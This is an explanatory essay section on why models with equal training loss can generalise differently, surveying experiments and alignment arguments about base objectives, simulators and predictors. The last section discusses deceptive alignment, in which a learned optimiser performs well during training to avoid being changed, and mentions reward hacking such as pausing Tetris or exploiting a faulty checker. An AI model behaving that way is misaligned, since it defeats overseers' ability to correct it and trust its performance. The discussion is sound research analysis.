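Average accuracy can also hide disagreements between copies of a model. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies chose different labels for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with about 25% of ImageNet photographs from the same categories. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on images from the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on images from a fifth type. A test on the original four types would not have shown a hospital using the fifth which copy to trust.

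### Language models with the same loss

Language models can also have equal losses and different abilities, even when the test text comes from the training source. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied this with artificial text whose true probabilities they could compute. They trained networks to fill in masked words, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on each network's internal numbers to recover hidden features of the sentences. The lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats:

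| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table's internal numbers are just the correct probabilities, so it has a perfect log loss, but it has the worst results on both tasks. The ordinary network must therefore have contained useful information about the sentences that is hard to recover from its predictions alone.

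Since the loss can't explain why ordinary training finds the more useful network, Liu and colleagues looked at the training procedure. Even at the minimum, single examples keep pushing the parameters around, as they did for Model A in the tea example. Liu and colleagues prove that, for very small learning rates, this noise makes the parameters drift along the set Γ of settings with the lowest loss:

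$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4}\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\text{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\big]$$

The trace measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around θ, so the drift moves the parameters towards flatter regions, where small changes to them hardly raise the loss. The trace was 19.3 for the deliberately spoiled network and 8.0 for the ordinary one. This fits the theory, but the proof covers plain gradient descent, and the experiments used a more elaborate version. The experiments also used text much simpler than real text, on which no model comes close to the lowest possible loss.

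*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives a more striking example with next-token predictors. Yang and Park trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and changed only the seed. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using only examples whose cities were all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Each model's best accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%, and pretraining loss was little help in identifying them.

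In a further experiment, Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the internal activations of a good one, and their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. When the poor models instead learned to copy the good model's next-token probabilities, their accuracy did not improve. They had already agreed with the good model on the most likely next token 81% of the time, and this training raised agreement to between 83% and 84%. These results suggest that the difference lies in the good model's useful internal map of the cities, which matching outputs did not transfer.

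This is strong evidence about small models in an artificial world. Yang and Park also copied activations between versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, trained on real text, and raised accuracy from 26% to 40% on questions that combine two facts. But seeds seem to matter less in ordinary language models than in the city experiment. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) trained 45 new Pythia models and found mostly consistent behaviour across seeds, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between models that differed only in their seeds. The larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did.

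### Changing the optimiser, the data or the objective

Developers can also influence which of several equally good models they get. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages and code, and a model can have a low average loss even if the best parameters for each source are far apart. Nexus favours updates that help several sources at once, which should bring those best settings closer together. In a simplified case where every loss has the same bowl shape, the expected loss on a new task is

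$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{train}} + \frac{a}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

where K is the number of sources, a is the steepness of the bowls and σ² measures how far apart their lowest points are. Two models with the same training loss can therefore differ on a new task.

At 3 billion parameters, the Nexus model had nearly the same pretraining loss as the ordinary model, but its accuracy on GSM8K was up to 15% higher. Some of the difference did appear in log loss, but only on text from outside the training sources, where the Nexus model's loss was 0.012 nats lower.

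Smaller training choices can matter too. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best model after further training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) compared adapting a model to a new language with and without some English in the training text. Validation perplexity was about the same, but the model trained without English became much worse at learning tasks from examples in its prompt.

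Developers who train models in fairly standard ways can still usually treat equal loss as a sign of equal general ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported a link between the two in *LLMs on the Line* (2025). *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that average benchmark results from several training strategies and model sizes all fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. Both results concern broad averages and fairly standard training, so they need not conflict with the findings above. The exceptions come from unusual optimisers, further training, and tests of abilities that the pretraining text hardly exercises.

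Few experiments isolate the effect of the objective. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) added variations to next-token prediction, such as predicting text from right to left. All seven modified models, with 150 million parameters each, scored higher on average across five benchmarks than the ordinary model, which averaged 41.0%. But they also had lower validation losses, so the varied objectives may have helped only by lowering the loss. The Tencent experiment with a modified reward for the right token is more informative, because its models reached about the same perplexity but differed in entropy and in their later progress in reinforcement learning.

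### What GPT-3's objective was

If a loss says nothing about unseen inputs, it is not obvious what GPT-3's training objective requires of the model on a new prompt. Alignment researchers call the objective used in training the base objective, and some have asked exactly what GPT-3's was. There are at least three answers:

| Base objective | On a prompt unlike the training data |
|---|---|
| Predict the next word of any text | The model does well if it predicts how the text really continues, but an invented prompt has no real continuation. |
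| Predict the next word, supposing the text is typical of the internet in 2019 | There is a best prediction for many new prompts, but people have to judge what typical text would contain. |
| Predict the next word in a random draw from OpenAI's weighted dataset | There is no right prediction if the prompt never occurs in the dataset. |

The weighted dataset comes closest to what OpenAI did. A stricter answer would count only the text GPT-3 was trained on, which included less than half of its filtered Common Crawl pages.

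Suppose no text in the dataset contains "The tea on Europa was", and one model continues it with "frozen" and another with "purple". If the base objective covers only the dataset, neither model has done badly by that objective. This troubled people who wanted to describe models that do well on their objective during training and then pursue something else, because such a failure seems impossible by definition if the objective doesn't apply outside the training data.

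Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, accepted the answer based on the weighted dataset and saw no problem in the gap. There is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on text it never saw, only about what signal it would have received. He argued that it is better to ask for GPT-3's "training story", which describes the kind of model the developers want and explains why their training should produce it rather than some other model, such as a deceptive one.

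Hubinger's reply fits the experiments well. The 278 city models had the same objective under any of the three definitions, so a more precise definition would not have predicted which of them would generalise. But a training story still needs a standard for new prompts. The loss doesn't supply one, so it has to come from what the developers want.

### Comparing a model with its training text

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested how closely trained models match their dataset. Izzo used an n-gram model with no limit on length to find the frequencies of the tokens that followed each string in the training text. A network that could represent any function would reach the lowest possible training loss by copying these frequencies. Izzo compared them with the predictions of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters,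 on about 84,000 strings chosen to include rare and common, short and long strings. The comparison used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. In the tea example, the total variation between Model B's predictions and the true probabilities is 0.38.

For a fifth of the strings, the distance was at most 0.0056, almost a perfect match. Many of these were templates or standard code that always continue the same way. Agreement generally improved with model size and training.

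Most of the strings at the other extreme, with distances close to 1, occurred only once or twice in the data. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" appeared once, so copying the data would mean giving a single next token a probability of 100%. The 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability widely. Under the training objective this is an error, but it is surely the better prediction for new text.

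Even some strings that occurred more than 10,000 times had large distances, mainly when many different tokens could follow them. Among common strings, the rank correlation between the entropy of the real continuations and the distance was 0.81 for the largest model. So the model had trouble reproducing genuine uncertainty even with plenty of examples, though it did better on longer strings.

Random variation in training is only part of the explanation. At the smallest size, models trained with different seeds differed more from each other than from the data, on average. At the two larger sizes tested this way, they were closer to each other than to the data, which suggests that the networks share a tendency that the loss formula doesn't specify.

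Izzo also tested a stricter version of the objective. Pythia's training cuts text into blocks, and each prediction uses only the text since the start of its block, so the stricter version counts only strings that began a block. The models' predictions were no closer to those counts than to counts of strings that began one or 1,024 tokens later. The models had learned to treat a string in much the same way wherever it appeared, although the objective did not require this.

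The study is limited to single next tokens, not long generated texts. It also doesn't cover prompts missing from the data, for which no frequencies exist. The two largest models were initialized with the wrong settings, which may have affected their results.

### Simulators and predictors

People have nonetheless tried to describe in general the kind of system log loss produces. Janus's 2022 essay *Simulators* compared GPT to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people and have no goals of their own, even when they govern something that does. Similarly, GPT can continue a text by a scientist or a liar, and the aims in that text belong to the character, which Janus calls a simulacrum. Scott Alexander's essay *Janus' Simulators* explains that older debates about AI safety were about agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions, and that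 Janus argued GPT is none of these.

The simulator account fits a good deal of evidence. Examples in a prompt changed GPT-3's predictions on LAMBADA without changing its parameters, and larger models repeated common misconceptions more often on TruthfulQA. But Janus claimed only that GPT is a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning roughly that training produced a system that does what the objective asks. The loss alone can't guarantee this. Izzo's results show that real models meet the condition unevenly even on their training text, and the entropy measurements by Cao and colleagues show that generated text drifts from the source. Defenders can fairly reply that an imperfect simulator, such as a weather model, is still a simulator.

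Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that imitation understates the task. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor the product to predict them, which is much harder. If a thousand primes seem equally likely, a model that can't factor has a loss of about 6.9 nats on the first prime in each line, while one that can has almost none. A model can therefore keep lowering its log loss by improving after it has become as capable as the writers. Adversarial training would not reward this further improvement, because a generator could choose the primes first and then produce a convincing line.

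This is a sound argument about the task, and it fits the finding that people are worse than small language models at predicting the next token. But the lack of a ceiling at human level doesn't mean that training will get past it, and GPT models can't factor large numbers unaided. One reply to Yudkowsky quoted Janus's description of the training objective as making the best possible predictions given the training distribution. The two accounts therefore agree about the objective and differ mainly over which word best describes the result.

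Alexander later argued, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, that labels like "next-token predictor" confuse levels of description. By his account, people are predictors too, since brains learn by predicting what the senses will receive next, but we don't conclude that a person doing algebra is only predicting sensations. Similarly, the label correctly describes what pretraining rewards but explains little about how the network predicts tokens.

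### Learned goals

Hubinger and colleagues considered a more worrying possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, searching possible actions for those that score well on its own objective. Training could favour search because it is useful for many tasks. The learned objective would only have to lead to good outputs during training, so it could differ from the base objective, as location differed from shape in the star and moon pictures. In the worst case, a system with a different goal would understand that it was in training and perform well to avoid being changed, so its loss would look just like that of a system without such a goal.

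The best reply is that a loss may permit a system that training is unlikely to produce. Log loss gives feedback on every token, and a network that used capacity on a goal unrelated to the text would have less left for prediction. But people write with goals in mind, so predicting their text well probably requires some ability to work out how a goal leads to actions. The system might later use that ability to pursue a goal of its own. The experiments above support the premise that networks with equal loss can work differently inside. None of them found a learned objective, and the star and moon network's failure can be explained without one.

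In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner pointed out that reward changes a system's parameters, strengthening whatever computations came before it. A system trained on reward will therefore not necessarily want reward, although people often assume it will. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens habits such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to press it. Log loss also acts on a model by changing its parameters, so a language model need not care about its loss.

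Turner's argument rules out the assumption that training a system with reward automatically makes reward its goal, but the system could still acquire that goal. If it tries many different tasks and understands how its trainers score them, doing whatever scores well could succeed more often than any collection of separate habits, and training would strengthen that tendency.

Known failures don't show whether a system has learned a habit or is pursuing a high score. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris and so never lost. It might have learned a habit of pausing when the blocks neared the top, or it might have been pursuing a high score, and it would behave the same way in that game in either case. To tell which, someone would have to stop the training, change the rules so that pausing lowers the score, and let the system find this out. A system with only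 the habit would keep pausing. The same difficulty arises with models that exploit a faulty checker.
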